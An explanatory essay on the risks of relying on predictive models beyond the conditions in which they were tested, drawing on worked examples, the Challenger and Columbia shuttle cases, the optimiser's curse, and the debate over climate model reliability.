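# Acting on a predictive model outside the conditions in which it has been tested

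## Models, forcings and the range in which a model has been tested

A predictive model is a simplified representation of a system, usually a set of equations solved by a computer, that is used to predict how the system will behave. Aircraft designers, weather services and climate scientists rely on such models. The evidence that a model works comes from comparing its predictions with what happens, and it applies most directly to conditions similar to those of the comparison. Many decisions need predictions for other conditions, such as the first flight of a spacecraft, an atmosphere with more carbon dioxide than instruments have ever measured, or inputs to an AI system that differ from those in its tests (which researchers call distribution shift). Engineers and statisticians have long asked whether to act on a model in such conditions, and the question is harder to answer when the action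 itself creates the new conditions.

### Fitting a model and testing it

A pan of water on a gas stove shows most of the ideas involved. Suppose that the kitchen is at 20°C and that someone wants to predict the temperature at which the water settles. A simple model is

T = 20 + kP

where P is the heat from the flame, in units of the lowest setting, and k is a parameter, a number that stays fixed while the model runs. Theory rarely supplies every parameter, so modellers estimate the rest from measurements. If the water settles at 40°C on one unit of heat and at 60°C on two, then k is 20. NASA (2026), in its handbook for modellers, calls this step calibration, or tuning: the adjustment of parameters to improve a model's agreement with data.

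Validation is a separate step from calibration. The modeller predicts a case not used in the fit, say three units of heat, and compares the predicted 80°C with the thermometer reading. Roy and Oberkampf (2012), in *Validation*, distinguish the two because calibration alone gives no estimate of a model's accuracy; the modeller must still check the calibrated model against new measurements. A flexible model can match the data used for tuning but predict other cases badly, so NASA advises modellers to tune on one portion of their data and keep the rest for validation.

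### Forcing, response and feedback

The state of a system is the set of quantities that describe it at a given moment, here the temperature and amount of the water. A forcing is an outside influence that changes the state, such as the flame under the pan, and the response is the resulting change. Climate scientists measure forcing in watts per square metre, as a change in the balance between the energy reaching the planet and the energy leaving it. Added carbon dioxide is a positive forcing, which warms the surface.

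Feedback occurs when the response strengthens or weakens the effect of the forcing. Hot water evaporates faster than cool water and the vapour carries heat away, so evaporation reduces the rise in temperature. When warming melts snow, it causes further warming, because the bare ground underneath absorbs more sunlight than the snow did.

A system is linear if its response R is proportional to the forcing, so that R(2F) = 2R(F), and if the effects of separate forcings add up, so that R(F + G) = R(F) + R(G). In a nonlinear system these rules fail. The pan in the example is close to linear between one and three units of heat. At five units the formula gives 120°C, but water in an open pan at sea level stays at 100°C and the extra heat turns it to steam. The effects of separate forcings also stop adding up. A flame of two and a half units and an electric element of the same power would each warm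 the water by 50 degrees alone, but together they warm it by 80 degrees, not 100. The formula has a structural model error, which is a mistake in the form of the equation that changing k cannot correct.

### The tested range

Measurements at one, two and three units do not establish what happens at five, so a modeller needs a record of which conditions have been tested. The tested range of a model, or its validated regime, is the set of conditions in which people have compared its predictions with what happened. Using the model between tested conditions is interpolation, and using it outside the tested range is extrapolation.

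A "condition" includes duration, scale and speed of change, as well as the value of each input. A formula corrected for boiling would pass a twenty-minute test at five units but fail once the pan boiled dry and the metal heated by hundreds of degrees. Scale matters because the bottom layer in a large vat can scald while the top is still cool. A glass dish that survives slow heating to 200°C may shatter if it reaches that temperature in seconds.

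Combinations of inputs are the easiest part to overlook. *Assessing the Reliability of Complex Models* (National Research Council, 2012), a US committee's study of how to judge simulations, gives an example with falling balls. Experimenters time a basketball and a baseball dropped from 20, 40 and 60 metres, and a bowling ball dropped from every ten metres up to 60. They use these twelve drops to calibrate two parameters, gravitational acceleration and an air friction coefficient. The model's inputs are the drop height and the ball's radius and density. The experimenters want to predict how long a softball would take to fall 100 metres.

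The height is plainly an extrapolation. A softball dropped from 40 metres is harder to classify. Its radius and density fall among those of the tested balls, but its surface may be rougher or smoother than theirs, and the model omits surface texture. On the most cautious reading the committee describes, an analyst would not rely on the model's stated uncertainty even for the softball. A foam ball as small as the baseball and as light for its size as the basketball, dropped from 40 metres, lies outside the tested range even though the tests included that radius, that density and that height. They did not include a ball with both a small radius and a low density, and the air would slow this ball far more than it slowed any of the other three.

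The number of possible combinations of inputs grows quickly, so most go untested. If a model has thirty inputs and each can be low or high, there are 2³⁰ combinations, just over a billion. The National Research Council concluded that in problems with many inputs virtually any new case is an extrapolation, and that no satisfactory mathematical definition separates interpolation from extrapolation outside very simple settings. Interpolation can also be unsafe, because the predicted quantity may jump between two tested points. The edge of a tested range is thus partly a matter of judgement. Being outside that range can't be enough to reject a prediction, since that would rule out almost every use of a complex model. The decision also has to take into account how far outside the case lies and in what respect.

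The tested range also depends on which quantity is being predicted. A model may predict the average stress in a machine part accurately and the maximum stress badly. For this reason, the National Research Council rejected calling a model "validated" without naming the quantity, the accuracy and the conditions. *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences* (Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz, 1994) went further, arguing that nobody can validate a model of a natural system and that agreement with observation can only partly confirm one. The two positions are closer than they sound, since the Council also treats validation as a body of evidence rather than conclusive proof.

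In January 2003, a piece of foam struck the space shuttle Columbia at launch. NASA engineers estimated the damage with Crater, a program for impacts on the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles, although the foam was about 400 times larger than the projectiles in the program's validated range. Crater predicted a hole deeper than the tile. The engineers discounted this, in part because Crater had overstated the damage in tests with small projectiles. They thus assumed that the program's known bias would hold outside the tested range. Columbia broke up on re-entry, though the fatal breach was in the edge of the wing, not in the tiles. NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024), first drawn up with the accident's findings in mind, sets requirements for how the agency's projects develop, use and report on models.

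### Weather forecasts and climate predictions

In *Confidence, uncertainty and decision-support relevance in climate predictions* (2007), Stainforth, Allen and colleagues compared weather and climate prediction to show why the range in which a model has been tested matters. The two share a good deal of code, because the atmospheric part of a climate model grew out of weather forecasting, but they differ in what can be checked.

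A weather service records each forecast and the outcome a day or a week later, so it can see how large its errors usually are and in which direction they tend. These records also let forecasters compare methods without arguing from theory. In a National Research Council example from Norman, Oklahoma, the National Weather Service's forecast of the next day's high was within 6°F on 90 percent of days, whereas for the rule "same as today", the margin was 14°F. Because forecasts can be checked against outcomes in this way, Stainforth and colleagues place weather forecasting closer to interpolation.

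No such archive exists for climate at the end of a century. The predicted climate has greenhouse gas concentrations for which there are no precise observations, and modellers replace each model long before the date it predicts. Records of past climate are not a substitute, because modellers used them to build the models, so a match is partly a result of fitting. Stainforth and colleagues argue that even a system proven reliable for the twentieth century would have no demonstrated reliability for the twenty-first.

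The contrast is one of degree. Some early projections can now be checked against outcomes, though only for the warming that has happened so far. Stainforth and colleagues were more confident in predictions of global average temperature than in predictions of regional rainfall. For global average temperature, much simpler calculations of the planet's energy balance agree with the complex models. They saw the range of possible futures in the models as a clear sign that cutting emissions was urgent, and did not take their argument as a reason to wait.

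### Which uncertainties more data can reduce

When a prediction is an extrapolation, how much it helps to collect more data depends on where the uncertainty comes from. Stainforth and colleagues distinguish five sources.

*Forcing uncertainty* is uncertainty about influences from outside the climate system, especially future emissions. Past data cannot resolve it because it depends on choices people have not yet made. It does little harm to a decision as long as the model reliably predicts what would follow from each choice.

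Uncertainty about the starting point comes in two kinds. *Macroscopic initial-condition uncertainty* concerns large, slow features, such as the pattern of temperature and salt in the oceans, that influence the climate for decades. Better measurements of them today would narrow the prediction. *Microscopic initial-condition uncertainty* concerns small, fast-changing details. Measuring them better improves the forecast for the coming days but makes no significant difference to the spread of weather decades ahead. Modellers can find out how large a spread this uncertainty produces by running one model many times from slightly different starts. In 49 such runs, eight-year averages of winter rainfall around the Mediterranean varied over a range of about 17 percent.

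*Model uncertainty* is doubt about which parameter values and which representations of processes such as cloud formation give the most informative results. Here the spread was wider, and across 408 versions of a climate model, doubling carbon dioxide changed the same winter rainfall by anywhere from a 28 percent fall to a 20 percent rise. Calibration ordinarily uses data from the tested range to reduce this uncertainty, but Stainforth and colleagues thought the gain would be small for climate models. If one model misses the observations by five standard errors and another by seven, they saw no sense in trusting the first more, because neither is realistic. They would still use observations to discard versions that do substantially worse than the best available.

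*Model inadequacy* means that no choice of parameters, process descriptions and starting points would make the model behave like the real system in all relevant respects. Observations can expose an inadequacy and point to the component that needs work, but they cannot show how much it matters in a state that nobody has observed. In a nonlinear model, even the direction of the resulting error may be unknown. Stainforth and colleagues compare the modeller to a lifelong resident of Spain who visits South Africa and allows for different speed limits, but does not realise that people there drive on the left. Later models have partly filled some of the gaps that they listed in 2007, such as the missing carbon cycle, but this progress does not measure the gaps that nobody has identified.

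In the kitchen example, a thousand more readings between one and three units of heat would determine k to several decimal places, but they would not make the model any better at predicting boiling.

### When the action leaves the tested range

Models needed for decisions usually have to extrapolate. Oliver, Terejanu and colleagues (2014) point out that the quantity of interest generally cannot be observed beforehand, or there would be no need to predict it. Roy and Oberkampf list four options for an engineer when the intended use goes beyond the tests: ignore the model's inaccuracy, recalibrate the model where data exist, extrapolate the error, or run more experiments.

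They illustrate the third option with hypothetical tests of a rocket nozzle. As pressure rises from 1 to 3 megapascals, the mismatch between predicted and measured thrust grows from 23 to about 29 newtons. Extending a straight line through those errors to 6 megapascals gives 35.6 newtons, and adding a statistical margin of 9.7 newtons brings the allowance to 45.3 newtons. This is more careful than ignoring the error, but it assumes that the error keeps growing along the same line. Such a line can miss an abrupt change, as one fitted to the behavior of water below its boiling point would.

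Where more experiments are possible, they are the better answer, and NASA urges its modellers to extend the tested range at every opportunity. But researchers can observe how the whole planet responds to a doubling of carbon dioxide, or to decades of solar geoengineering (cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight), only if someone creates those conditions. Smith and Stern (2011), in *Uncertainty in science and its role in climate policy*, note that a model may support useful probabilities within one regime and misinform its users beyond it, and that the risks in climate policy are largely one-off. They add that people can still choose rationally without probabilities, and that doing nothing is also a choice with consequences. Policymakers may therefore have to decide whether to take an action that would itself move the system out of the tested range and be the first real test of the prediction.

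## Why a good fit to past data does not secure predictions beyond them

The formula for the pan of water fitted its measurements but failed once the water boiled. An invented system with one variable shows how an error too small to notice can cause such a failure.

### A small error that grows

Suppose that a forcing F acts on a system whose state is x, and that x really changes at the rate

dx/dt = F − x + x³/3

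The forcing pushes x up. The term −x pulls it back towards zero, more strongly the further x is from zero. The term x³/3 is a feedback that adds to the push. This term is about 0.0003 at x = 0.1, but about 0.33 at x = 1.

A modeller who has seen only small forcings leaves the feedback out. In the resulting model, dx/dt = F − x, the system settles where the push equals the pull, at x = F. The real system settles where F = x − x³/3, which gives a slightly higher x for small forcings and a much higher one for large forcings:

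| Forcing F | Real steady value of x | Model's value | Model too low by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.100 | 0.1 | 0.3% |
| 0.3 | 0.310 | 0.3 | 3% |
| 0.5 | 0.558 | 0.5 | 10% |
| 0.6 | 0.729 | 0.6 | 18% |
| 0.65 | 0.868 | 0.65 | 25% |
| 0.7 | none nearby | 0.7 | – |

Suppose the tested range ends at F = 0.3 and measurements scatter by about 5 percent. An error of 3 percent cannot be detected from any single reading, and calibration makes it even harder to see. If the modeller fits x = kF to the real values at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, k is about 1.025 and the error at 0.3 shrinks to less than 1 percent. But at F = 0.6 the calibrated model's prediction is still 16 percent too low.

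### The threshold

The last row of the table shows a different kind of failure. A steady state needs a value of x at which x − x³/3 equals F. As x increases from zero, this expression rises until its slope, 1 − x², reaches zero at x = 1, and then it falls. Its largest value for positive x is therefore 1 − 1/3 = 2/3.

When the forcing F is between zero and 2/3, the system has a steady state with x below 1 and returns to it after a small disturbance. Above 2/3, the push exceeds the pull at every positive x, so x rises without limit in this equation. In a real system, some process that the equation omits would eventually stop the rise. F = 2/3 is a threshold, a level of forcing beyond which the system leaves its present state for a distant one. Lowering the forcing again may not bring the system back, a property called hysteresis.

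A short trial could miss the threshold even if F were beyond it. At F = 0.7 the net push at x = 1 is only 0.7 − 2/3, or about 0.03, so x moves very slowly there. Starting from zero, x takes about eight units of time to reach 1, whereas the model's x is within 5 percent of its final value after three. Someone who stopped the trial after five units would find x near 0.9 and hardly moving, and might well conclude that it was settling, although it would run away by about sixteen units if the trial continued.

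### Why data from below 0.3 cannot locate it

Noise is only part of the difficulty. If the measurement errors are random, averaging about ten readings at F = 0.3 would begin to show that x = F is too low there, and a careful modeller might go on to discover the feedback. That would still not settle whether a threshold exists. Consider a second system with one more term, which opposes the feedback when x is large:

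dx/dt = F − x + x³/3 − x⁵/10

At F = 0.3 the steady states of the two systems differ by about 0.1 percent. With 5 percent noise, it would take around 10,000 readings to tell them apart. But the second system has no threshold. The slope of x − x³/3 + x⁵/10 is 1 − x² + x⁴/2, which is positive for every x, so the system has a steady state at every forcing. At F = 0.7 it settles at about 0.87. Even perfect readings could not rule out another process that starts only when x passes 0.5, as boiling starts only at 100°C.

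Researchers dispute how often small errors in a model's equations have such large consequences, but engineers who build models from measurements take the possibility seriously. In *Nonlinear System Identification*, Schoukens and Ljung (2019) compare a linear system's response to a flat plane, which a few points determine. They compare a nonlinear system's response to a curved surface, where measurements in one region give no information about other regions. They advise engineers to avoid extrapolation "at all cost" unless they know the surface's shape from physical insight. They also note that when a model has structural errors, an engineer can reduce their effect in one region by giving more weight to the data there, but this makes the model's errors larger elsewhere.

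### Model discrepancy

Statisticians have a standard way to write down the gap between a model and reality. Kennedy and O'Hagan proposed it in 2001:

observation = model + discrepancy + noise

In symbols this is z = η(x, θ) + δ(x) + ε. Here η(x, θ) is the model's output for input x and parameter values θ, and ε is the measurement error. The model discrepancy, δ(x), is the difference between reality and the model's output when θ has its best values. Averaging many readings reduces the effect of measurement error but not the discrepancy. The discrepancy also varies with the input, so it may be negligible in the tested range and large elsewhere. In the worked example it is 0.01 at F = 0.3 and 0.13 at F = 0.6.

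Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan (2014), in *Learning about Physical Parameters*, studied the effect of leaving out the discrepancy. Their example is an imaginary "simple machine" that turns effort x into work y. The model is y = βx, where β is the machine's efficiency before any losses and has a true value of 0.65. Friction wastes a larger share of the effort as the machine works harder, so the real output is 0.65x/(1 + 0.05x).

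*Inverting an Imperfect Model* (O'Hagan, 2014) reports the results of fitting the straight line to simulated measurements with x between 0.1 and 4. With 11 measurements, the estimate of β was 0.562, with a standard deviation of 0.029. With 91, it was 0.571, with a standard deviation of 0.012. The estimate barely changed, but because the standard deviation shrank, the estimate went from three standard deviations away from the true value to more than six. With unlimited data, the analyst would be certain of the wrong value, 0.565.

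The best-fitting slope also depends on where the measurements lie. Unlimited data between 0.1 and 2 would give a slope of 0.605, and unlimited data between 2 and 6 would give 0.529, so a line fitted in one range is the wrong line for the other. At x = 6, the slope of 0.565 predicts 3.4 units of work, but the machine produces 3.0. Using the true efficiency of 0.65 as the slope, with no allowance for friction, gives 3.9, which is even further off.

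In a second example of O'Hagan's, an object in a hot liquid warms up and then cools as the liquid cools. The model has the wrong formula for the cooling, and the data end before the object reaches its peak temperature. An analyst who fitted the model to 91 measurements from the first unit of time would predict a peak of 19.4, give or take 1.6, at time 5.0. The real peak is 12.2, at time 2.2.

Adding a discrepancy term helps with part of this. Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan represented δ(x) by a Gaussian process, a statistical description of an unknown smooth curve, and assumed only that the curve was as likely to lie above zero as below. Predictions inside the data, such as at x = 1.5, became accurate and improved with more measurements. At x = 6, more measurements between 0 and 4 made no difference, and at larger x the predictions got worse. Far from the data, the Gaussian process provides no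 information about the discrepancy, so the prediction reverts to the calibrated straight line. The margin of error widens, but O'Hagan warns that it may still be too narrow.

The estimate of β stayed wrong too, because the measurements determine only the sum of the model and the discrepancy. At x = 1 the machine produces 0.619. The model's prediction could be 0.65, with a friction loss of 0.031, or 0.5, with an unexplained gain of 0.119. For any β there is a discrepancy curve that matches the data perfectly.

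The analyst can choose between them only by using outside knowledge. Friction causes no loss when the machine is idle and a greater loss as the effort rises, so O'Hagan required the discrepancy to start at zero and then become more negative. Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan recovered the true efficiency only with realistic assumptions of this kind. To extrapolate, the analyst must also know how the discrepancy behaves where there are no measurements, which O'Hagan calls "seriously challenging".

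### The Challenger launch

In January 1986 NASA had to decide whether to launch the space shuttle Challenger in unusually cold weather. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of its booster rockets. *Bayesian Reanalysis of the Challenger O‐Ring Data* (Maranzano and Krzysztofowicz, 2008) reports that the 23 earlier launches with usable records took place at temperatures between 53 and 81°F, and that the forecast for Challenger was 31°F.

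The night before Challenger's launch, staff of NASA and the booster manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, discussed the cold by telephone for three hours. Their chart showed only the seven launches after which inspectors had found damaged O-rings. These included both cool and warm days, so some participants saw no effect of temperature (Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley 1989, reprinted in Cherry's *Challenger*). Including the 16 launches without damage makes it clear that damage was more common in the cold. In the records listed in Simonoff's *The Flight of the Space Shuttle Challenger* (1999), all four launches below 65°F had damage, against three of the 19 warmer ones. Thiokol recommended going ahead, and Challenger broke apart shortly after take-off when hot gas leaked through a joint.

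Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley used only data available before the launch. They fitted a curve relating O-ring damage to temperature and combined it with estimates of the steps from a damaged ring to the loss of the shuttle. They estimated that the probability of a catastrophic joint failure was at least 13 percent at 31°F and would have been at least 2 percent at 60°F.

The estimates for 31°F were very uncertain. The National Research Council's *An Improved Critical Item Risk Assessment Procedure* (1988) put the probability that hot gas would erode the main O-ring in any one joint at 0.95, with a 90 percent interval from 0.5 to 1. The shuttle would be lost only if the backup ring also failed, and there was little evidence on how often that would happen. The Council made a simplified calculation that assumed the backup ring would fail in a quarter of the cases in which gas eroded it. The resulting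 interval for the probability of a joint failure somewhere on the shuttle was 0.01 to 0.12.

Even these intervals assumed that the curve had the right form. Draper (1995), in *Assessment and Propagation of Model Uncertainty*, fitted the erosion data with six alternatives. One, in which temperature had no effect, fitted badly. The other five were nearly indistinguishable between 53 and 81°F, but their average estimates for a single joint at 31°F ranged from 0.54 to 0.97. Combining all six, weighted by how well they fitted, widened the 90 percent interval to between 0.33 and 1. Draper estimated that the earlier flights gave about as much information about a joint at 31°F as observing one joint at that temperature would.

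The choice of data also mattered. Simonoff's fit to all 23 launches implies a damage probability of 0.82 at 31°F, and leaving out one odd launch at 75°F raises it to 0.96. Fygenson (2008), in *Modeling and Predicting Extrapolated Probabilities with Outlooks*, concluded that data cannot resolve uncertainty about the model outside the range they cover, and proposed that decision-makers choose a curve based on how pessimistic they want to be.

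None of this weakens the case for postponing the launch. At 66°F and above, four of 114 joints had shown damage, or about 3.5 percent. The lower end of Draper's widened interval, 0.33 to 1, is more than nine times that rate. Draper also reports an analysis by Lavine that assumed no particular curve, only that joints fail independently and that cold never makes them safer. It gave the same range. Its lower end is the share of joints damaged on the coldest earlier launch, two out of six.

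The engineers had good reason to think that cold made the joints less safe, because rubber hardens in the cold and a hard ring takes longer to seal a joint. Thiokol mentioned this in the fax recommending the launch, but also wrote that the temperature data were not conclusive. An extrapolation can therefore justify a warning even when it can't supply a reliable number, provided there are independent reasons to expect the effect to go in that direction and the decision would be the same across the whole plausible range. The analysts who drew the warning from the data, however, already knew how the flight had ended.

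Several models can also predict the same direction and all be wrong. Draper describes how a group of energy experts compared ten economic models of the oil price in 1980. Under the group's main scenario, the forecasts for 1986 ranged from roughly $27 to $51 a barrel and averaged about $39. The actual price was about $13. In its summary, the group was mostly uncertain about how fast prices would rise and did not seriously doubt that they would. All ten forecasts used the same assumptions about supply and demand, and one of the group's eleven other scenarios came much closer to what happened. In the O-ring case, by contrast, the predicted direction was based on the known behaviour of rubber as well as the flight records.

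### The optimiser's curse

The weather determined the temperature at the Challenger launch, but decision-makers often use the model itself to choose the conditions, by searching for the option with the best predicted result. This search favours options whose predicted results are too high, an effect that Smith and Winkler (2006) called the optimizer's curse.

In Smith and Winkler's example, three options are each worth exactly zero. An analyst's estimates of their values are right on average, but each has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so an analyst who picks the option with the highest estimate should expect to be disappointed by that amount. The expected disappointment shrinks when the options' true values differ, though more slowly than *The Optimizer's Curse* first reported. According to *Correction to "The Optimizer's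 Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007), when the true values are one unit apart, the analyst picks the best option 73 percent of the time and the expected disappointment is 0.54. When they are three units apart, the figures are 98 percent and 0.07.

The curse is worse when some options lie outside the tested range, because the errors there are larger. Suppose a familiar option is worth 10, and the model's forecast for it is equally likely to be 1 too high or 1 too low. An untested option is worth 8, and its forecast is equally likely to be 5 too high or 5 too low. The familiar option's forecast is then 9 or 11, and the untested option's is 3 or 13. Half the time the untested option looks best, and anyone who picks it expects 13 but gets 8, when the familiar option would have given 10. The forecasts for both options are right on average, but the untested option looks best only when its forecast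 is too high.

The same thing happens when a decision-maker pushes a model to a limit. Suppose the operator of the system in the worked example profits from a higher forcing but must keep x at or below 0.8. According to the model x = F, the best choice is F = 0.8. The real limit on F is about 0.63, and F = 0.8 is beyond the threshold, so x runs away. If the model had overstated the response, the operator would have stopped too early and lost some profit.

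The usual correction is to trust forecasts less the larger their likely error. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, notes that Smith and Winkler used hierarchical Bayesian analysis, as did a similar paper a year later. Such an analysis pulls each estimate towards the typical value for options of its kind, and pulls unreliable estimates hardest. If options like those above are usually worth about 9, give or take 2, a standard formula keeps 80 percent of the familiar forecast's distance from 9 and only 14 percent of the untested forecast's. A forecast of 13 for the untested option becomes 9.6, and a forecast of 11 for the familiar option becomes 10.6, so the familiar option now has the higher forecast. Choosing by the corrected forecasts halves the number of wrong choices.

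But the calculation depends on the typical size of the error for the untested option, which is 5 here. Nobody can measure that error before trying the option, so the analyst has to estimate it from knowledge of how the system works, as with the friction in the simple machine.

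## When a model can be trusted beyond its tests

Frigg, Bradley and colleagues (2014) argue in *Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices* that even the slightest structural error in a nonlinear model can make its probability forecasts misleading. They therefore reject, for nonlinear models, what they call the closeness-to-goodness link, which is the assumption that a model close to the truth will give predictions close to the truth. People who rely on a model in untested conditions often make this assumption. If Frigg and colleagues are right, many models would be unsafe to base decisions on, inside the tested range as well as outside it.

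### The fish pond

Their example is a pond of fast-breeding fish. The state r is the number of fish as a share of the most the pond can hold, and it changes once a week. The forecaster uses the logistic map, a standard formula for a population that grows when it is small and crashes when it is crowded:

next r = 4r(1 − r)

The true rule has a small extra term that involves the fourth power of r. If y stands for the model's prediction, 4r(1 − r), the true value a week later is

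y − 0.02y(1 − y)

From the same starting point, the two rules never differ by more than 0.005 after one week, or half a percent of the pond's capacity. But the logistic map roughly doubles small differences every week, on average. For a pond that starts at 0.2, the results are:

| Week | Model | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| 2 | 0.922 | 0.925 |
| 4 | 0.822 | 0.790 |
| 6 | 0.971 | 0.896 |
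| 8 | 0.402 | 0.931 |

A small error in the starting count would grow in the same way, which is known as the butterfly effect. To allow for it, Frigg and colleagues ran 1,024 slightly different starting points through each rule and sorted the results into 32 bands. The share of results in each band was its forecast probability. After two and four weeks, the forecasts from the two rules overlapped fairly well. After eight weeks they hardly overlapped, and the model gave a very low probability to what happened. The true rule, with the same uncertainty about the start, would still have given a sound forecast.

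They then repeated the calculation with 2,048 different sets of starting points. At eight weeks the two forecasts agreed in only about a quarter of the cases, and in almost half they were about as far apart as in the first run. The forecaster cannot tell from the model alone which kind of case he is in.

Even the four-week forecasts led to losses when used repeatedly. Frigg and colleagues simulated a casino that used them to set the odds for bets on the fish population. The gamblers followed simple rules and had no information that the casino lacked. The casino started with £1 million and was bankrupt by about the fortieth round in all 2,048 runs.

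Frigg and colleagues want modellers to assume that a nonlinear model is structurally unstable until they can argue otherwise. A model is structurally stable, roughly speaking, if a small change to its equations changes its behaviour only a little. No general theorem shows that nonlinear models have this property, and Frigg and colleagues take some theorems to suggest that many lack it. They admit that the step from these theorems to bad probability forecasts is plausible but not proved. They also accept that imperfect models can provide insight and support less detailed predictions, and they do not doubt that humans are changing the climate.

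### The reply

Frigg and colleagues call the damage done by small structural errors the hawkmoth effect, after the butterfly effect. Nabergall, Navas and Winsberg (2018), in *An Antidote for Hawkmoths*, reply that nobody has shown the effect to be widespread.

Their main objection is that structural stability is a very demanding guarantee, since it requires every sufficiently similar system to behave in essentially the same way. A system lacks it if, however narrowly "similar" is defined, at least one similar system behaves differently, and the difference need not be large. A model can therefore lack structural stability even if almost every small error in it would be harmless. The solar system is not structurally stable, but astronomers' models of it predict very well. The theorems also do not establish how likely a given model is to be unstable. In their usual form, they do not apply to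 the fish pond, because they concern rules that can be run backwards. The pond's logistic map cannot be run backwards, since populations of 0.3 and 0.7 both lead to 0.84.

Nabergall and colleagues also reject the claim that the two fish-pond rules are close. They prove that a modeller can mix a small enough amount of any other bounded rule into a model and keep the largest one-step error below any chosen limit. Some of the resulting rules will diverge quickly from the original and others will stay near it indefinitely, so it is unsurprising that one diverges within eight weeks. The example would matter for climate science if climate modellers tended to make errors of that sort, but it provides no evidence that they do.

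Trusting a model beyond its tests seems to require separate evidence in each case. Climate modellers report that most small changes to a model's structure make little difference to the climate it produces, but there are exceptions. Viscosity, the internal friction of air, has little effect in most of the air around a wing, but equations that leave it out cannot explain how the wing produces lift. Seven to ten days before Hurricane Sandy struck, the main European weather model predicted that it would hit New York, while the American one predicted that it would head out to sea. Differences between the models affected the forecasts more than uncertainty about the initial weather conditions did.

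Nabergall, Navas and Winsberg denied in a 2017 draft of *An antidote for hawkmoths* that any general mechanism turns a small model error into a large one. They dropped that passage from the 2018 version, where they accept that very small changes in a model's structure can sometimes change its output greatly.

Part of the original argument still holds despite this reply. A model's closeness to the truth does not by itself justify trusting it, because in some systems a small error in the model's structure soon produces large errors in its forecasts. Running the same model from many starting points will not reveal the structural error, because every run contains it.

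The claim about the "slightest" error is too strong, however. Structural error does the most harm when a forecast is more precise than the model's accuracy justifies. In the pond, the damage depends on how large the model error is compared with the uncertainty about the starting population. If the forecaster knew that population only to within 0.01, the forecasts from both rules would cover the whole range by week eight and largely agree. They would give little information, but they would not mislead.

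The pond example also involves no unfamiliar conditions, so a forecaster with good records could find the fault by comparing eight-week forecasts with the outcomes. McSharry and Smith, in *Consistent nonlinear dynamics*, describe a test that locates the states in which a model's errors are too large for measurement noise to explain. The earlier threshold example is harder, because checks at low forcings could not reveal the threshold. Anyone who wants to act on an extrapolation needs a reason to expect it to be accurate, although Nabergall and colleagues are right that mathematics alone does not put the burden of proof on the modeller.

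Otto, Ferro and colleagues (2015) argue in *On judging the credibility of climate predictions* that judging a prediction's credibility means predicting how large its error will be. A model's physics or track record should count only so far as it changes the expected size of that error.

### Physical laws and mechanisms

A law such as the conservation of energy has passed tests in far more conditions than any single model that uses it, so it can support a prediction outside the model's tested range. Such laws are most useful when they limit what can happen, as the boiling point does for the pan of water, or show the direction of a change, as the hardening of cold rubber did for the O-rings.

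This support extends only to what the laws describe, and a model may leave out a process that obeys them. The Antarctic ozone hole depends on chemical reactions on the surfaces of cloud particles. Nabergall and colleagues point out that a model without those reactions would never have produced the hole, however many times modellers ran it from different starting points.

Models also solve the laws only approximately. HadCM3, the British climate model behind the official UK climate projections of 2009, divided the world into cells about 300 kilometres wide. It made mountain ranges such as the Andes too low and too smooth, and it used approximate formulas for clouds, which are too small for such a grid. The projections nevertheless gave probabilities for squares 25 kilometres wide. Under medium emissions, for example, they gave a 50 percent chance that summer rainfall in central London would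 be 20 to 30 percent lower in 2080.

Frigg, Smith and Stainforth (2013), in *The Myopia of Imperfect Climate Models*, argue that known errors in climate models make their detailed projections an unsafe basis for decisions. They accept that the world is warming, largely because of human activity, but object that the models' physics cannot support that level of detail.

For most climate predictions, Otto and colleagues consider a model's construction weak evidence of how well it will perform, because it is hard to trace how each flaw affects the result. They add that knowing a model contains errors therefore does not justify predicting that it will perform badly. This is a further reason to reject a general presumption against nonlinear models.

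### Predictions published before the outcome

Predictions published before the outcome are a better test of a model than past records already used to tune it. *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) compared 17 projections of global average surface temperature, published between 1970 and 2001, with the temperatures observed from each projection's publication until 2017, or until the projection ended. Ten were consistent with the observed warming, four showed too much warming and three showed too little.

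A projection can fail in this comparison because the model responds wrongly to a forcing, or because the modeller guessed future emissions wrongly, which is not an error in the physics. To separate the two, Hausfather and colleagues compared the warming per unit of forcing in each projection with that in the real world. By this measure, 14 of the 17 projections were consistent with observations.

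James Hansen's 1988 projection, which featured in testimony to the US Congress, overestimated warming by about 54 percent in the scenario that he and his co-workers thought most plausible. Part of the error came from the forcing, which grew 27 percent faster in that scenario than in the best estimate of the real forcing. After allowing for this, the model was about a fifth too sensitive, which is within the margin of error.

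The rise from ten to 14 consistent projections probably overstates the improvement. Estimates of the real forcing are uncertain, which widens the margin of error for many of the projections and makes it easier for them to count as consistent. Hausfather and colleagues also gave each projection a skill score, on which 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than predicting no change. The average score was 0.69 by both measures.

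A projection can also be right because two errors cancel. Several models from the 1970s ignored the time the deep ocean takes to absorb heat, which made them warm too much for a given forcing. But they also left out every human influence except carbon dioxide, so their forcing was too small and their temperature projections came out about right.

This record is still impressive, especially for the earliest models. Scientists in the early 1970s thought that the world had been cooling for several decades, so nobody could have produced those projections by extending the recent trend. But the record is not equivalent to 17 independent trials, because all the projections were tested against the same few decades and some came from the same model. It also covers a single quantity over at most 40 years, during which temperature rose roughly in proportion to the forcing. A model can pass that test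 and still miss a feedback that becomes important only with stronger forcing.

Otto and colleagues suggest that a model's track record can be useful even when a new prediction is unlike the old ones. If the new prediction is harder, its error will probably be at least as large as the errors already observed. They tested this reasoning on the climate model HadCM3, using one run of the model to predict another that started slightly differently. About 90 percent of the one-year predictions of global temperature were within 0.1°C. As they expected, the ten-year predictions were less accurate.

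A bound of this kind guards against overconfidence, but it does not limit how large the error could be. To set such a limit, the modeller needs results from tests that are harder than the prediction. Otto and colleagues warn that tests that give a useful limit may be hard to find.

### Tests on past climates

The distant past provides some of the hardest tests. At the Last Glacial Maximum, about 21,000 years ago, the air contained only 190 parts per million of carbon dioxide, and great ice sheets covered much of North America and northern Europe. Researchers infer the temperature from proxies, natural traces such as the chemistry of fossil shells. By one estimate, the planet was 5.6°C colder than just before industrialisation (range 4.4 to 6.8°C), a much larger change than any that thermometers have recorded.

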